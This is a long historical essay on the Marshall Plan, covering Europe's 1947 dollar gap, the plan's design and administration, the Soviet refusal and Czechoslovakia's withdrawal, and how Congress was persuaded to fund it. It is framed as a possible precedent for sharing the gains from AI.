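# The Marshall Plan as a precedent for sharing AI wealth to win partners

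## Europe's shortage of dollars and the American offer of June 1947

The Marshall Plan, officially the European Recovery Program, was the American programme of economic aid to Western Europe after the Second World War. Secretary of State George Marshall proposed it in a speech at Harvard University on 5 June 1947. Between April 1948 and the end of 1951 the United States spent about $13 billion on it, mostly in grants. Sixteen countries received the money, and by 1955 thirteen of them belonged to NATO, the American-led military alliance. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and kept its Eastern European satellites out of the plan.

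Politicians have wanted to repeat the plan ever since. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Marshall Plan* (2018), lists calls for new Marshall Plans for the Middle East, Iraq, refugees and the countries that Ebola struck. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue similarly that the country that leads in AI should win partners by sharing the gains. All of them assume that a country far ahead of others can bind partners to itself by sharing its wealth. In 1947 the United States had the world's dominant economy and Europe badly needed American goods, so the case is about as favourable to the idea as history offers.

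### Working factories and no dollars

By early 1947 much of Europe's industry was running again. Output had regained its prewar level in many countries, though not yet in Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy or the Netherlands. The recovery was also uneven across industries. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Extension of the European Recovery Program* (1949), the countries that later joined the plan generated 48 percent more electricity in 1947 than before the war but made 31 percent less crude steel. Much of the steel shortfall was in Germany. Western Europe used 28 percent less finished steel than before the war, but 18 percent more if the Bizone (the joined American and British occupation zones of Germany) is excluded.

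The victors had divided Germany into four zones and could not agree on a peace treaty. German heavy industry, which used to sell coal, steel and machinery to its neighbours, was working far below capacity, partly because American policy had at first aimed to keep it small. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl points out that, as a result, the United States shipped the same kinds of goods across the Atlantic and paid for them with aid. From July 1945 to the end of 1947 Europe received roughly $11 billion in American aid, more per year than the Marshall Plan would provide. The extreme winter of 1946–47 disrupted food rationing and worsened the shortage of coal and power, and a drought spoiled the wheat crop.

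America had wheat and coal to sell, but Europe could not earn or borrow enough dollars to buy what it needed there. This shortfall was called the dollar gap.

An imaginary country whose factories all work needs a million tons of American grain and five million tons of American coal each year. At roughly the delivered prices American officials were using in May 1947, $100 a ton for grain and $20 a ton for coal, these imports cost $200 million. The country sells $80 million worth of goods for dollars, so it falls short by $120 million a year. If it starts with $180 million in gold and dollars, it can cover the gap for eighteen months with no visible sign of trouble. Then the reserve runs out, and the country can afford only two-fifths of the grain and coal it needs. Short of coal, the factories make less, exports fall, and the gap widens. Selling more to the neighbours does not help, because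 they have no dollars to spare and pay in francs or lire, which American grain merchants have no use for.

On 28 May 1947, William Clayton, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, told colleagues that Europe was running a dollar deficit of $5 billion that year just to keep up a minimum standard of living, according to the State Department's *Summary of Discussion on Problems of Relief, Rehabilitation and Reconstruction of Europe*. Europe was importing 30 million tons of American coal and 12 million tons of bread grain, which together cost at least $1.8 billion, more than a third of the deficit. Governments could not solve the shortage by letting people freely exchange European money for dollars. Britain lifted its controls that same year, but holders of pounds rushed to change them, and it gave up after six weeks.

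Part of the food shortage originated within Europe, as Marshall explained in his speech. Factories in the towns made too little for farmers to buy, so farmers saw no point in selling grain for money they did not trust. They turned fields over to grazing and fed grain to their animals. The cities went hungry, and governments used dollars they needed for machinery to buy food abroad.

American officials thought hunger could bring communists to power in France and Italy, where the communist parties were already large. In a memorandum of 27 May, Clayton warned of revolution if living standards fell further. Marshall had returned from a failed conference in Moscow on the German treaty convinced that the Soviet Union wanted Europe's economy to collapse, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004). "The patient is sinking while the doctors deliberate," he told Americans by radio on 28 April.

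### What Marshall offered

Marshall gave the speech after lunch rather than at the formal morning ceremony, according to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *The Speech*. It contained no sum of money, no list of countries and no treaty. In *Secretary of State George C. Marshall's Speech on the European Recovery Program*, Marshall (1947) said that for three or four years Europe would need far more American food and other essentials than it could pay for, and that the United States should help close the gap. He wanted aid to provide "a cure rather than a mere palliative" instead of being handed out crisis by crisis. He said openly that Europe's troubles would hurt the American economy.

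Marshall offered American cooperation to any government willing to assist in recovery, but not to any that manoeuvred to block the recovery of others. He said the policy was directed against hunger, poverty, desperation and chaos, not against any country or doctrine. The offer was therefore formally open to the Soviet Union, which refused it within weeks.

Marshall left the plan to the Europeans, who were to agree on what they needed and what each would contribute, then bring Washington a joint programme. America would give "friendly aid in the drafting" and support the programme as far as was practical. This was an unusual way to offer money, and his advisers had argued about it for weeks.

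### Why the Europeans had to write the plan

George Kennan ran the Policy Planning Staff, which the State Department had set up on 5 May to consider long-range policy. In a lecture the next day, reproduced in the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Problem of US Foreign Policy after Moscow* (1947), he argued that Soviet strategy counted on an economic crisis in America and on American failure to provide leadership for Europe's recovery. Later that month his *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff* set out tentative principles for an aid programme. The aid should support a separate scheme of economic collaboration that a European country had started, and it should run for four or five years, until Western Europe no longer needed charity. Washington should not talk of loans where nobody could plausibly repay them, and it should be able to stop the aid at once if communists sabotaged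 or misused it. The programme should also remain open to Czechoslovakia and other states in the Soviet orbit.

At the meeting of 28 May, Kennan argued that unless the Europeans acknowledged the plan as theirs, powerful groups would load the whole burden on the United States and blame it for every failure. Two colleagues, Benjamin Cohen and Willard Thorp, disagreed. They said that Europeans had shown they could not agree on such things, and that any plan they did agree on might be unsound. Charles Bohlen, another official, proposed a compromise in which the United States would press the Europeans hard to plan and tell them that this was the only politically possible basis for American aid. The Harvard speech came close to Bohlen's position.

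Clayton's memorandum demanded that the United States run the aid program, and he stood by that demand in *The Reminiscences of William Lockart Clayton* (Clayton, 1962). He had watched the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), the wartime allies' relief body, spend mostly American money while the recipients voted on its use, and both he and Congress thought it extravagant. He also wanted European countries to lower their trade barriers, on the model of the customs union of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, but the French planner Jean Monnet persuaded him that they were still too weak to do it at once.

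By Clayton's account of the summer of 1947, "European initiative" had a narrow meaning. When sixteen countries met in Paris in July, he insisted that they form a permanent organisation to examine one another's economies, and that it continue after the aid ended. Some delegates said they would rather go without the money, and the conference chairman, Sir Oliver Franks of Britain, warned that the demand might wreck everything. Clayton told one reluctant delegate that perhaps they had better forget the whole enterprise. Three delegations went home on a Thursday to consult their governments, and all three accepted on Monday. Clayton was recalling this with pride some fifteen years later and got at least two dates wrong, so he may have exaggerated the drama. Still, it matters for the larger question that the countries that balked needed the aid less than France and Italy did.

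The prospect of aid may also have had an effect. Late in 1947, while the programme was still only a proposal, Kennan's Policy Planning Staff, which was judging its own idea, reported in the State Department's *Résumé of World Situation* that the communist advance in Western Europe had halted for the time being. It named the hope of American help as one important cause among several.

### How much, to whom, and through whom

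The Congressional Research Service puts total Marshall Plan aid at $13.3 billion up to June 1952. Other estimates range from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion, depending on which dates and related programmes they include.

| Recipient | Aid ($ million) | Share of country totals |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3,189.8 | 24.7% |
| France | 2,713.6 | 21.0% |
| Italy | 1,508.8 | 11.7% |
| West Germany | 1,390.6 | 10.8% |
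| Netherlands | 1,083.5 | 8.4% |
| Greece | 706.7 | 5.5% |
| Austria | 677.8 | 5.2% |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 559.3 | 4.3% |
| Denmark, Norway, Turkey, Ireland, Sweden, Portugal and Iceland | 1,088.7 | 8.4% |
| Regional funds | 407.0 | – |

Grants made up more than 90 percent of Marshall Plan aid, whereas most American aid before 1948 had been loans. Congress at first set aside $1 billion of the first year's money for loans and guarantees, but the plan's administrator declined to lend more than that because repayments would worsen the dollar shortage he was trying to end.

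The Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), one of the two organisations that ran the plan, was American and held the money. Congress kept it separate from the State Department, partly because the Republican majority distrusted a department under a Democratic president. Its head, Paul Hoffman, was a Republican and the president of the carmaker Studebaker. The ECA had a regional office of 600 people in Paris under Averell Harriman, and a mission in each recipient country. Hoffman approved programmes and individual projects, and could end a country's aid.

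The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC) was the permanent body that Clayton had insisted on. According to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Analyzing the Marshall Plan* (2014), each country wrote a four-year programme, the OEEC reviewed and revised it, and the ECA then amended it. The OEEC also recommended how to divide the money each year, and its members bickered because the total kept shrinking. The Senate committee thought it remarkable that sixteen sovereign states had shown one another trade and production data they had previously kept secret. The committee was recommending more money for the plan at the time, but governments rarely share such data with their neighbours.

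Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service. The Spanish chronicle *Documentos extranjeros* (2021) gives the date of the first bilateral agreement, a treaty setting out a recipient's obligations. The State Department's *Administrators of the Economic Cooperation Administration* (2024) gives the date the ECA ended.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 June 1947 | Marshall speaks at Harvard |
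| 12 July 1947 | Sixteen countries meet in Paris to draft a joint programme |
| September 1947 | They ask the United States for $19 billion over four years |
| 17 December 1947 | President Truman signs $522 million of stopgap aid for France, Italy and Austria |
| 3 April 1948 | The Economic Cooperation Act becomes law and creates the ECA |
| April 1948 | The recipients found the OEEC |
| 28 June 1948 | Italy signs the first bilateral agreement |
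| 1949 | The OEEC asks its members to remove import quotas |
| 1950 | Members start the European Payments Union, a clearing system that lets them trade with one another using few dollars |
| September 1950 | The ECA announces that a growing share of aid will go to rearmament, after war breaks out in Korea |
| December 1950 | The United States suspends aid to Britain |
| 10 October 1951 | The Mutual Security Act abolishes the ECA and transfers its functions |

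Some historians date the end of the plan to 30 June 1952, the day Congress had originally set.

### From an order for wheat to a delivery

If the French government wanted American wheat, it put the wheat in its programme, the OEEC reviewed the programme, and the ECA decided whether to pay. If the ECA agreed, it sent an American bank a letter of commitment, promising to cover the cost. The bank then opened a letter of credit for the purchase, and the American supplier collected dollars in the United States. According to Time, more than $1 billion went through commercial banks this way before the ECA offered recipient countries accounts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that they could draw on directly. European importers ordered most goods through their usual suppliers, but the ECA barred private traders from buying and shipping grain.

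The first cargo left before much of this was in place. Time's *Quick Steps* describes longshoremen at Galveston, Texas, levelling 328,000 bushels of hard winter wheat in the hold of the *John H. Quick* while Hoffman, in Washington, had yet to appoint a deputy. The ship sailed on 17 April 1948, according to the Truman Library (1948), and the American ambassador met it at Bordeaux. It carried about 9,000 tons of wheat, worth some $900,000 at the 1947 price of a little over $100 a ton.

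The French still paid for grant-funded wheat, but in francs. The francs stayed in France, in a counterpart fund of local currency that a recipient country set aside to match its grants. American taxpayers paid the American seller in dollars. The grant thus solved the one problem France could not solve for itself, which was changing francs into dollars.

Some of those dollars bought food from outside the United States. The ECA could buy from any source, and the Wanganui Chronicle's *U.S. Food Shipment for Britain* (1948) reported that the first food the agency authorised for Britain, $33.5 million of wheat, flour and bacon, came from Canada. The mix of goods also changed quickly. Food, feed, fertiliser and fuel fell from about half of the dollar aid in early 1948 to 27 percent in 1949, while raw materials and machinery rose from a fifth to about half. Wheat eased the dollar shortage for only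 a season, but machinery could produce exports that earned foreign currency for years. The George C. Marshall Foundation's *Examples of Marshall Plan Aid* includes Ford's British company, which got money for machine tools to build cars, trucks and tractors for export.

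## Why the Soviet Union refused, June to July 1947

Marshall's offer was open to the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders seriously considered accepting it for about a month. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (1994) reconstructs that month from telegrams and memoranda in newly opened Soviet archives. It contains separate reports by Scott Parrish, an American political scientist, and Mikhail Narinsky, a Russian historian. Parrish found no record of the Politburo's discussions, so claims about Stalin's motives rest on what he told visitors and what his subordinates wrote to one another.

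### A cautious interest

Four days after the Harvard speech, Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, cabled that he already saw the outlines of a Western European bloc aimed at his country. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, was slower to decide. He underlined the passages about the harm that Europe's collapse would do to the American economy, and marked in the margin the points about Europeans taking the initiative and Americans only supporting them. Parrish infers that Molotov suspected a trap but also saw a chance of reconstruction credits. Parrish admits that underlining is weak evidence, but a former member of Molotov's secretariat told Narinsky much the same in 1992, recalling that Molotov wanted something like Lend-Lease, the wartime programme through which America had supplied its allies.

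The Soviet leaders acted as if the American offer might be real. On 10 and 11 June a deputy foreign minister asked British and French diplomats in Moscow how much aid the Americans were considering and on what terms, but learned nothing. On 21 June the Politburo agreed to discuss the offer with Britain and France in Paris. The next day Molotov told the Polish, Czechoslovak and Yugoslav leaders that he would like them to ask to join the programme.

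Molotov had also asked Evgenii Varga, an influential Soviet economist, to explain American motives. Varga replied that the United States was heading for a slump, with output down by a fifth and ten million people out of work. He argued that it therefore had to sell goods abroad on credit, even to customers who would never pay, and would seek as much political advantage as it could from loans it needed to make anyway. He did not recommend refusing. If he was right about the slump, a patient negotiator might get the credits without the political terms. Novikov, in a second and gloomier cable, also advised going to Paris, because he thought the Soviet Union could shape the programme and hinder the bloc from inside the talks.

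The hosts, British foreign secretary Ernest Bevin and his French counterpart, Georges Bidault, each told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviets would refuse, and that they would go ahead "full steam" if they did. They invited Molotov anyway because the communists had just left the French and Italian governments, and openly snubbing Moscow could have set off a political crisis in both countries.

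### The Paris talks, 27 June to 2 July

Molotov brought more than a hundred people to Paris, which suggests he had not come just to refuse, and a French diplomat found him unusually mild on the first day. His instructions, which he had drafted himself, were to find out the size, form and conditions of the aid, to insist that each country make its own plan, and to object to any terms that limited a country's sovereignty. He was also to oppose any scheme that would hold back industry in Eastern Europe and leave it selling raw materials to the West.

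Molotov first proposed asking Washington how much it would give and whether Congress would vote for it. Nobody who knew American politics could expect an answer, as Karel Kaplan and Vojtech Mastný point out in *Stalin, Czechoslovakia, and the Marshall Plan*. Molotov soon dropped the question, and the ministers turned to how Europe should apply.

Molotov would accept a plan in which each government listed what it needed and the ministers added up the lists and sent the total to America. He would even accept a steering committee, provided it did not look into any country's resources and gave Germany and its wartime allies at most a consultative role.

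Bevin and Bidault wanted a joint programme. A committee would examine what each country produced and lacked, work out who could supply whom, and ask America for the rest. If each country had submitted its own list, Poland, for example, would only have had to name the grain and machinery it wanted. In a joint programme it would also have had to disclose how much coal it mined and discuss how much should go west. Since 1945 the Soviet Union had used bilateral agreements to turn Eastern Europe's trade towards itself, and a joint programme would have pulled some of that trade back. Molotov called the proposal an infringement of sovereignty. Bevin and Bidault thought it was the only kind of request worth making, because Congress was tired of piecemeal aid to one country after another.

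They also disagreed about Germany. Its coal had driven Western Europe's growth before the war, and the British and Americans thought recovery depended on it. The Soviet Union wanted Germany to pay $20 billion in reparations, partly from current factory output. Steel that German mills made for a Western programme could not go east as reparations, and it would help restore a country that had invaded the Soviet Union six years before. The Soviet Union also had a veto in the four-power council that governed Germany, but would have none in a new European committee. Molotov asked for assurances that the programme would not endanger reparations or raise Germany's industrial capacity, but did not get them.

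Early on 30 June Molotov received a coded telegram from his deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, with Soviet intelligence on talks in London between British ministers and Clayton, the American under secretary of state. According to the telegram, the two sides had agreed that the plan should reconstruct Europe through committees outside the United Nations, that Germany was the key to it, and that they would oppose reparations from current German production. The report was largely accurate. A British note of the talks records the hope that the scheme would cover all of Europe, but also that the Americans would be satisfied to start with the West. Narinsky concludes that the two governments had already decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union, which is somewhat stronger than the note's wording.

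That day Molotov restated his position in the meeting, and his delegation made it public. He then telegraphed Stalin that he expected no joint decision. On 2 July he refused to take part, warned that the Anglo-French plan would split Europe into two groups of states, and left. Narinsky thinks this was a serious blunder, and so did Bidault. Bidault said that September that Molotov could not have lost if he had stayed, but "had chosen the only way to lose for sure."

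### Changing orders to Eastern Europe

On 4 July Britain and France invited 22 governments to a larger conference in Paris on 12 July. The Soviet Union would not attend, but Stalin and Molotov could not decide what the Eastern Europeans should do. Parrish and Narinsky reconstruct the orders Moscow sent to their communist leaders.

| Date (1947) | Recipients | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia | Ask to take part in the programme |
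| 5 July | Eight communist parties | Go to Paris, speak against the plan, then walk out with as many other delegations as possible |
| 6 July, evening | Poland, Yugoslavia | Send envoys to Moscow to agree on a common line |
| 6 July, a few hours later | Eight communist parties | Give no answer before 10 July |
| 7 July, night | Eight communist parties | Do not go, and give whatever reason suits you |

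Benn Steil's history of the plan dates the start of the Cold War to the last of these cables, according to a review by Military History and Heritage Victoria.

Poland followed the orders late and reluctantly. On 7 July its foreign minister told the American ambassador he was certain Poland would attend. Two days later he called the ambassador back to say it would not. The ambassador found him apologetic and concluded that someone higher up had overruled him. Romania had been less committed to attending. The Wilson Center's *Romania and the Marshall Plan* describes Romanian diplomats in June studying the Soviet press for hints of Moscow's view because Soviet officials were telling them so little. After Molotov's walkout they received direct briefings, and they declined the invitation despite further explanations from the West.

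Czechoslovakia had already accepted its invitation when the reversal came. Klement Gottwald, the leader of the communist party, headed a coalition government that included several non-communist ministers. Jan Masaryk, the foreign minister, had checked with the Soviet chargé d'affaires, who raised no objection, and on 4 July the cabinet voted unanimously to go. When the chargé delivered the new order on 8 July, Gottwald told him that he could no longer change the decision and that "the government will not support us." He flew to Moscow the next morning with Masaryk and Prokop Drtina, the minister of justice.

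### Stalin and the Czechoslovak ministers

Narinsky writes that an enraged Stalin demanded the Czechoslovak ministers' visit to Moscow, but Kaplan shows that the Czechoslovak cabinet had decided on it on 4 July, before Moscow changed its mind about Eastern European attendance at the Paris conference. The ministers also wanted to use the visit to discuss trade and a Czechoslovak treaty with France.

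Stalin apparently saw Gottwald, the Czechoslovak prime minister, alone first. Eugen Loebl, a trade official, remembered waiting with colleagues who thought Gottwald was asleep. Then Gottwald walked in wearing his hat and coat and announced that he had reached an agreement with Stalin. Gottwald's telegram home, which the American embassy in Prague obtained, also refers to two meetings that day.

The full Czechoslovak delegation met Stalin and Molotov late in the evening. Stalin told them that he too had at first thought it right to go to Paris and leave if necessary. Reports from his ambassadors had convinced him that the great powers were using credits as a pretext to form a Western bloc and isolate the Soviet Union. He said the main creditor would be the United States, since neither France nor England had "a kopeck". He told the delegation that Czechoslovakia's friendship with the Soviet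 Union depended on the matter. He also said that Sweden and Switzerland were still wavering and that a Czechoslovak delegation in Paris might sway them.

Masaryk and Drtina explained that Czechoslovakia relied on the West for 60 to 80 percent of its raw materials and trade, and that people feared poverty if the country cut itself off. Masaryk asked whether they could attend for one day and leave the next. Molotov had ordered almost the same thing four days earlier, but Stalin now said that any attendance would be "a break in the front". Masaryk then asked for some consolation. Gottwald mentioned that the country needed at least 300,000 tonnes of wheat, and Stalin said he could supply 200,000, along with barley and oats. Stalin also wanted to buy pipes, railway wagons and electric motors. The wheat was worth about $20 million at the $100 a ton that American officials then estimated for delivered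 grain. Austria, with a smaller population, later received $678 million from the Marshall Plan.

The cabinet in Prague cancelled its acceptance on 10 July according to Kaplan, or on 11 July according to Narinsky. Masaryk reportedly told friends that he had gone to Moscow as the minister of a sovereign state and come back as "a lackey of the Soviet Government".

Judging by the minutes, Stalin did not have to push very hard. He had no troops in Czechoslovakia, and the communists did not control its cabinet. Yet Masaryk, who was not a communist, volunteered that all parties agreed to do nothing against Soviet interests, and promised that Prague would act without delay. Mastný traces this to a policy that President Edvard Beneš had followed since 1943. Stalin also played on the ministers' fear of invasion by reminding them that France had once failed to honour its obligations to Czechoslovakia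 and that their Soviet treaty promised immediate help. Czechoslovakia wanted American goods and had much to lose without Western trade, but its ministers valued Soviet friendship more, and the Marshall Plan offered no protection against an invader.

### What moved Stalin

Stalin told the Czechoslovaks that he refused because he feared a Western bloc, and the final cable to the communist parties warned of a bloc that would include West Germany. Other evidence from his meeting with the Czechoslovaks supports this explanation. He was demanding that Britain agree to a treaty clause forbidding either country to join measures aimed at the other, and Mastný thinks Stalin wanted the same clause in Czechoslovakia's treaty with France.

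Stalin was unlikely to tell a neighbouring state's ministers that he feared losing their country, so the evidence for that fear comes mostly from his conduct. As late as 5 July he wanted the Eastern Europeans in Paris. He changed his mind over the next two days, while Prague and Warsaw were showing how much they wanted the aid. Parrish gives this great weight, because Stalin might have tolerated an American bloc in Western Europe but not American influence on his own border. The fear was reasonable. Bevin had told Clayton in June that "Russia cannot hold its satellites against the attraction of fundamental help". Molotov said in old age that accepting the aid would have made the Soviet Union dependent on the Americans, and that the danger was greater for the Czechs and Poles.

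The intelligence from London probably hardened Molotov's manner more than it changed his position. He had left Moscow with instructions not to let the conference evaluate national resources, and Narinsky concedes that this alone ruled out agreement. Molotov had already cabled on 29 June that his proposal and the French one differed fundamentally. The telegram of 30 June could add evidence that the British and Americans had settled their main points beforehand.

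Ideology may better explain why the Soviet leaders went to Paris than why they left. Varga's forecast of an American slump fitted Marxist theory and suggested that the United States badly needed foreign buyers. Mastný believes that the Soviets overestimated their chance of getting the plan on their own terms, which would explain why they had not prepared their allies for a rejection.

Pressure from other communist parties had a small effect. The 6 July order to delay cited "friends" in some countries who opposed going to a conference that the Soviet Union was boycotting. Moscow had also heard that Yugoslavia meant to stay away. But Georgi Dimitrov of Bulgaria wanted to attend, because a refusal would make his country look like a puppet, and Gottwald said he could no longer withdraw. The final order overrode some of these parties.

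### Whether the Americans wanted a refusal

Before the Harvard speech, Marshall asked his advisers what to say if reporters asked whether the offer included the Russians. American Heritage's *The Plan the East Rejected*, an essay from about 1990, summarizes Kennan and Bohlen's reply as "Don't worry". They said the plan would require recipients to open their industrial accounts, and Stalin would never agree to that. Bohlen saw an advantage in a refusal, which would let the United States identify communism "with the evils of misery, hunger, chaos". Congress would probably have rejected a plan that included the Russians, but excluding them would have looked hostile.

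The historian Günter Bischof gives a milder account in *The Advent of Neo-Revisionism?* (2005). He notes that Kennan wanted the United States "to play it straight" and make at least a token effort to include everyone. When asked directly, Marshall said the aid was open to all countries west of Asia. Charles Kindleberger, a State Department economist, had argued since 1946 for a programme covering the whole continent, but he too was relieved when Molotov walked out, because he and his colleagues had imagined that "the Russian bear could choke the program to death by embracing it."

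The American planners expected a refusal, and several of them welcomed it. But this does not show that they invented the conditions to provoke one, because Clayton forced the same inspection of national economies on reluctant Western delegates. The offer to Eastern Europe also seems to have been more sincere than the offer to Moscow. Marshall and his officials had decided that the Eastern European countries could join if they stopped trading almost exclusively with the Soviet Union, which made that offer more dangerous for Stalin than the one to Moscow.

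### Could a more flexible West have prevented the division?

Cox and Kennedy-Pipe (2005), in *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy?*, argue that American policy did as much as Soviet actions, and perhaps more, to divide Europe. They suggest that division was possibly the outcome Stalin wanted least, since the Soviet Union could not win a long and expensive economic contest. They argue that the Soviet turn to confrontation came after the Paris talks had failed, and that the terms of the aid pushed Stalin into building a bloc for which the West then held him solely responsible. They accept that he sealed Eastern Europe's fate, but think that a more accommodating approach in Paris might have prevented the two hostile blocs.

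Bischof replies that they leave out Germany. The Americans had stopped reparations deliveries to the Soviet zone in May 1946, and the British and American zones were operating as one by January 1947, so the division of the continent was under way before Marshall spoke. He also says that they offer no new Soviet evidence that Stalin was ready to make concessions. Communists were forcing Hungary's prime minister into exile in the same weeks that American officials were designing the plan. He doesn't think Washington was trying to pull Eastern Europe out of the Soviet sphere, since it had never cared much about the region and could live with losing it.

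In their reply, *The Tragedies of American Foreign Policy*, Cox and Kennedy-Pipe (2005) repeat that the United States would not accept Soviet influence in Eastern Europe, and that American officials sealed the fate of the countries there by trying to roll it back. They say they meant to distil the two powers' strategies, not to give a full account of the German complications. Robert Gellately, by contrast, holds that it was "overwhelmingly Stalin's actions" that led to the Cold War (quoted in The Washington Times, 2013). Leffler ranks the Marshall Plan as the most successful American foreign policy programme of the period, but adds that it raised tensions.

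The Soviet records support Cox and Kennedy-Pipe on the order of events. Stalin was still exploring the offer until Molotov went to Paris, and the harsher policy came afterwards. But Germany is too prominent in Molotov's instructions and in the cable of 7 July to leave out of the explanation. It is also hard to see what the West could have conceded. It could have accepted separate national lists, but Congress was unlikely to fund them, and Molotov also wanted his demands on German reparations met. Looser terms for Prague and Warsaw alone would not have helped, because on 9 July, before the conference had set any terms, Stalin objected to the Czechoslovaks attending for even a day. A friendlier reception in Paris might have delayed the break and perhaps given the Czechoslovak coalition more time, but the records that Parrish and Narinsky published give little reason to expect more.

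### The trade treaties, the Cominform and Prague

Stalin then tied Eastern Europe more closely to the Soviet economy through a series of trade treaties signed that summer, a policy that became known as the Molotov Plan. In September, Vyshinsky (*Vyshinsky Speech to U.N. General Assembly*, 1947) accused the United States of using relief as a political weapon, in violation of a resolution the General Assembly had passed the previous December. He said the Marshall Plan would place Europe under American control and use West German heavy industry to build a hostile bloc.

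In the same month nine communist parties met at Szklarska Poręba in Poland and founded the Communist Information Bureau, or Cominform, to coordinate their work. Andrei Zhdanov, the Soviet party secretary who ran the meeting, told the delegates that there were now two camps, an imperialist one led by the United States and a democratic one led by the Soviet Union. Parrish found that the early drafts of Zhdanov's speech do not contain this formula, and he takes its late addition as a sign that the Soviet leaders were improvising a response to the Marshall Plan. The drafts are undated, though, and Stalin's part in them is unknown.

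Zhdanov scolded the French and Italian communists for putting their hopes in elections and told them to fight the plan directly. Within two weeks, violent strikes broke out in both countries. The strikes disrupted production for a while, but they pushed the two governments to the right and closer to the United States.

In Eastern Europe, communists suppressed or absorbed the remaining opposition. Rudolf Slánský, the Czechoslovak delegate at Szklarska Poręba, had reported that his party still faced strong opponents and was particularly weak in the foreign ministry, which would have negotiated any Marshall aid. In February 1948 most of the non-communist ministers in Prague resigned over the communists' control of the police. Gottwald replaced them with his own supporters and took full power while the US Congress was debating whether to fund the Marshall Plan.

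## Persuading Congress to pay, 1947 to 1951

Marshall could offer aid, but only Congress could fund it, and in 1947 Republicans controlled both houses. President Truman, a Democrat, faced an election in November 1948 that politicians in both parties thought he could lose. Americans wanted lower taxes and had already paid for some $11 billion in aid to Europe since the war. Arthur Vandenberg, the Michigan Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote in November 1947 that Marshall would have "a helluva time" with his plan in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, opponents called it "money down a rat hole" and said it would cost $129 for every man, woman and child in the country.

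Congress also votes on foreign aid twice. An authorisation sets the rules and a spending limit. An appropriation then releases the money, often less than the limit. Different committees handle the two steps, so the plan's supporters had to win both times.

### Reports, trips and a first bill

On 22 June 1947 Truman met congressional leaders and agreed to set up three committees. Vandenberg had asked for one of them, a panel of private citizens to judge what the United States could safely afford. Averell Harriman, then Secretary of Commerce, led it and was its only government official. Its members included many industrialists, which helped answer the charge that the plan was socialist. Julius Krug, the Secretary of the Interior, studied whether the country had the physical resources for the plan. Edwin Nourse, the president's chief economic adviser, studied how the extra exports would affect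 prices and production at home.

All three reports were favourable. Krug found that American productive capacity was ample. Harriman's committee warned of "definite sacrifice" but thought that losing Western Europe to communism would cost more. Its estimate of the money needed was close to the State Department's, and the head of the World Bank thought the figure a bare minimum. Vandenberg (1948), opening the Senate debate with his speech *The Battle for World Peace and Stability*, called this agreement between independent estimates little short of amazing. It is less impressive than he made it sound, because all the estimates were made the same way, by adding up each country's expected dollar gap.

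The House of Representatives sent its own select committee to Europe to investigate. Christian Herter led it, and its members included Richard Nixon, then in his first term. Some of them visited 22 countries in six weeks. The State Department sponsored other tours, and by the autumn more than 214 members of Congress, about two in five, had been to Europe.

France, Italy and Austria could not wait for the main programme, so Truman asked for $597 million to supply them with food and fuel over the winter. Time reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee tentatively cut this to $489 million, with $87 million of the cut coming from Italy's share. Congress authorised the full amount, and Truman signed the act on 17 December 1947. Six days later Congress appropriated only $522 million, the figure usually given for interim aid. Congress's *Appropriations for Foreign Aid, Welfare of Indians,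 and Tax Refunds* (1948) includes a further $55 million, because the first sum would run out before the Marshall Plan had any money.

### Vandenberg's terms

On 19 December, Truman sent Congress the main proposal, for about $17 billion over four and a quarter years, including $6.8 billion for the first fifteen months. Vandenberg backed the plan and began working to make it acceptable to Congress.

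Senator Arthur Vandenberg began by having the $17 billion figure removed from the bill. He considered it an educated guess and feared that Europeans would read it as a promise, not understanding that "one American Congress cannot commit another." The State Department agreed at once.

The administration had wanted the State Department to run the programme. Many in Congress wanted an experienced businessman with a free hand, but Vandenberg also thought the country could not have two Secretaries of State. He asked the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, for advice, which the bill largely followed. The administrator of the new agency, the ECA, would rank with the heads of departments. If the Secretary of State thought one of the administrator's decisions conflicted with foreign policy, the two would discuss it, and the president would settle any remaining disagreement. A bipartisan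 advisory board and a "watchdog" committee of seven senators and seven representatives would monitor the administrator's work. Congressional leaders also required that the administrator be a Republican and a businessman, so Truman chose Hoffman.

Vandenberg's committee then cut the first authorisation from $6.8 billion to $5.3 billion, but it also shortened the period from fifteen months to twelve. The monthly rate fell only slightly, from about $453 million to $442 million. Senators could point to a saving of $1.5 billion, and the next Congress would have to review the programme in January 1949, knowing how the first nine months had gone.

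He got less than he wanted for the later years. The Senate bill authorised whatever sums proved necessary until mid-1952, so Congress would vote each year only on the appropriation. The U.S. House of Representatives, in its report *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948* (1948), wanted to review both the authorisation and the appropriation every year, and the House prevailed.

### Public opinion and the coup in Prague

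In the early autumn of 1947 only half of Americans had heard of the Marshall Plan, and many of those opposed it. By December two-thirds had heard of it and 17 percent were opposed. During those months cabinet members toured the country giving speeches, and a Citizens' Committee for the Marshall Plan began work under two former Secretaries of War, Henry Stimson and Robert Patterson. Its 300 or so prominent members wrote articles, circulated petitions, paid for women's groups to hold meetings and lobbied Congress. Most large business, farm and religious organisations came to support the plan. The campaign probably caused much of the change in opinion, but the communist strikes in France and Italy during the same months may also have contributed, and the polls do not show how much each mattered.

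Some Americans also hoped the money would unite Europe. A correspondent in Washington, whose dispatch appears in the New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2020), heard the customs union of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg mentioned at every congressional meeting he or she attended. The correspondent wrote that every sign that Europeans would cooperate helped the bill.

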